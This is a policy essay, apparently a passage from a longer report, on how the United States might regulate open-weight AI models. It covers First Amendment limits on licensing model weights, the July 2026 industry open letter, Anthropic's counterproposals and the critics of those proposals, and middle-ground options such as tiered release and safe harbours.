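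The comparison with source code is imperfect. Programmers write code that other programmers can read, whereas a training process produces weights, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. Still, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they publish weights as part of sharing their results. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the text a model produces deserves protection, but a court could protect all of that text and still let the government restrict the distribution of the model's weights.

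The government may be able to regulate weights even if they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule on weights would have a better chance of being upheld if it targeted a model's tested abilities, such as breaking into networks, and not the opinions in its output.

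A licensing scheme faces a harder test because it requires permission before publication, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such scheme should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

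1. The licensing body must decide within a short, fixed period.
2. If it wants to stop publication, it must go to court and prove that it has good reason.
3. The court must decide quickly.

The Court has also required licensing laws to set clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission for reasons of their own. For open weights, these principles would mean a published level of danger above which the government could block a release, perhaps a month for testing, and a prompt hearing if the government objects. A month's delay is a small burden on a developer compared with the harm from a release that nobody can reverse. But the government would have to prove the danger quickly, with a limited number of expert testers, and if it missed the deadline the developer could publish.

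The Trump administration's testing arrangement, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system, would do badly by these standards if it became compulsory, because of its secrecy. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A statute with explicit powers and safeguards would probably stand a better chance in court than an order based on export rules that Congress designed for other purposes.

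### The July 2026 letter

The best-known argument against restriction is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just shown that a Chinese open-weight model could approach the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

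The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. A later version on Microsoft's website lists 273 names, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations choose a cheap model for a simple task and avoid dependence on one supplier. They expect competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies to lower costs. They also think outside researchers can find faults in open models that would stay hidden in closed ones, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They want the government to fund shared data and testing tools, help start-ups get computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

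The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them on release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It then asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For open weights, that standard would often delay protections until the dangerous files had spread, though it is reasonable for a product that a company can recall. The signatories also do not promise to do anything themselves, such as test models before release.

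Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running open models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that build on them. Jensen Huang, who led the letter, is no longer Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November chip rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving him. Non-profit signatories such as Mozilla and EleutherAI have less to gain financially. OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to closed models, so their support is more surprising, though the letter committed them to nothing.

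### What restrictions would cost

The benefits lost to a restriction depend on which models it covers. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers, or a company that wants to classify invoices cheaply, rarely needs the most capable model in the world. A rule that covered only a few exceptionally dangerous models would therefore preserve most of the benefits to privacy and competition that a rule covering all open weights would eliminate.

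Brookings gives an example of the competitive benefit. Much of a model's commercial value comes from the "harness", the software that turns it into a product for a task such as programming. A closed provider will build only a few harnesses for its model, whereas anyone can build one for an open model. A strict rule makes this benefit harder to preserve, because developers of demanding products want the best model they can get.

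National independence has become a stronger argument for open weights since June 2026, when a decision in Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from two leading models for nearly three weeks. A downloaded model would have kept working. But open weights do not make a country fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan works, notes that leading companies' advantage increasingly lies in the infrastructure, safety tools and services around a model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving away weights to sell everything around them, which creates a new dependence.

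The harm to cyber defence is the hardest to avoid, because defenders gain most from the models that a safety rule would hold back. A closed service can give them access, but its provider decides who counts as a defender and may refuse legitimate requests that look like attacks. A hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be among the first partners a company invites. Researchers studying how to control advanced models face a similar problem. Any rule that delays the most capable open models should therefore give defenders and researchers early access, as the American testing order is meant to do for critical infrastructure.

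### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, he argued, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

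1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

He also disputed the letter's claim about defence. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This objection is stronger for biology than for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before an attack. He would settle the question in each case by testing.

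Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the outcome. It sells access to closed models, has released no open-weight ones, and was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Open models compete with it on price. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal.

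Critics doubt that Anthropic's alternative is much less restrictive than a ban. Masnick wrote in a headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Limits on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's cheapest rivals, and compulsory tests would be harder for open models to pass because testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2026), meaning that Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Other critics regard distillation as a normal technique and note that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

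These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's proposals carefully, especially the level at which tests would become compulsory. But they don't show that the proposals are wrong, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show that the letter is wrong. People with different interests have reached similar conclusions about testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours compulsory safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. A reply to the letter in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but said there was no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

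### Proposals between a ban and a promise

Several proposals combine voluntary and binding measures. They deal with different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | What it reaches | Does it need law? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | New models from developers who take part | No for one company, yes to bind its rivals |
| Safe harbour for developers who test | New models from companies that fear lawsuits | Yes |
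| Public funding of safer open models | Ordinary users' choice of model | Public money, but no new duties |
| Duties on hosting and computing companies | Casual misuse, and misuse of models too large for a home computer | Only for companies that won't act voluntarily |
| Stronger defences in society | Harm from any model, including old copies | In some fields |

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on its assessed risk. A developer could test the model with its safeguards removed and compare the result with a danger level set in advance. It would publish a model well below that level, give vetted partners access to one near it, and keep a more dangerous one closed. It could open the model further as defences improved. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a simple voluntary version of this. A company can adopt these tiers on its own, but it will lose customers to less careful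 rivals unless they have to do the same.

A safe harbour would protect developers from some lawsuits if they met certain conditions. For example, a developer that ran approved tests, published the results and stayed below the danger level would not be liable when a stranger altered its model and misused it. A developer that skipped the tests or hid a bad result would lose this protection. This would give companies a reason to test without forbidding anyone to release a model. It would do little to influence a developer that American or European courts cannot reach, and it would do harm if the approved tests examined the model only with its refusals intact.

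Public funding could make safer open models more attractive. A government could pay for computing power on condition that developers filter dangerous biological information from the training data and test altered versions of their models before release. Filtering adds little to the cost of training. The July letter's signatories already want public support for computing and testing tools, and might accept these terms. Businesses might then choose a subsidised model over a less carefully tested one, but criminals would still choose whichever model was most useful for crime.

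Duties on hosting and computing companies could still work after a model is released. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. The law could require cloud companies to monitor customers who run open models, and platforms to remove models that people have altered for criminal purposes. The November chip rule already makes data centres responsible for knowing where some of their customers' parent companies are. These duties would affect the largest models most, because few people can run them at home, and would have almost no effect on small models that run on a laptop. They would also take away some of the privacy that attracts legitimate customers to open models.

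In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also call for society to prepare for misuse. Software companies can repair flaws faster, banks can confirm large transfers through a second channel, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. These are the only measures in the table that work equally well against foreign models, old copies and anonymous attackers. Some need a law, such as one requiring all DNA suppliers to screen. These measures also shift the burden of risky releases from developers to everyone else, so relying on them alone would give developers little reason to be careful.

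### Whether domestic rules lower risk or move users abroad

A rule that binds only American developers would affect criminals and ordinary users differently. A criminal wants the most useful model and has no reason to care where it comes from. The rule would therefore delay criminals only if it held back a model that is better at something dangerous than any foreign open model.

Ordinary users would notice a broad restriction much more. If American open models became scarce, businesses and universities that need a downloadable model would probably turn to Chinese ones. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the day after the June directive against Anthropic. This shows how quickly an alternative can appear, but not how many customers switched. Chinese models already had the largest share of Hugging Face downloads without any American ban on open release, so users were already choosing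 them for quality and price.

This shift would not make misuse much more common, since changing models does not lead a legitimate business to commit fraud. The main drawbacks would be lost income for American developers, greater dependence on Chinese suppliers, and less Western influence over how developers test open models. Some services might also become less safe for their users if they moved to models with weaker safeguards.

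The size of these drawbacks depends on the details of the rule. A month of tests for a handful of the most capable models would drive few users away. Moonshot itself waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and releasing its weights. A liability rule that made every open release legally risky would drive away many more users and add little safety, because most of the models it discouraged would be no more dangerous than those already available.

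Legislators could avoid pointless restrictions by exempting any model that a foreign open model already matches, but each new Chinese release would then raise the level of danger that American law permits. No domestic rule can fully avoid this problem. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would hurt it too. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an emergency channel for advanced AI in September 2026. A shared biology test for open models would be a modest subject for those talks, and neither country would have to accept the other's laws.
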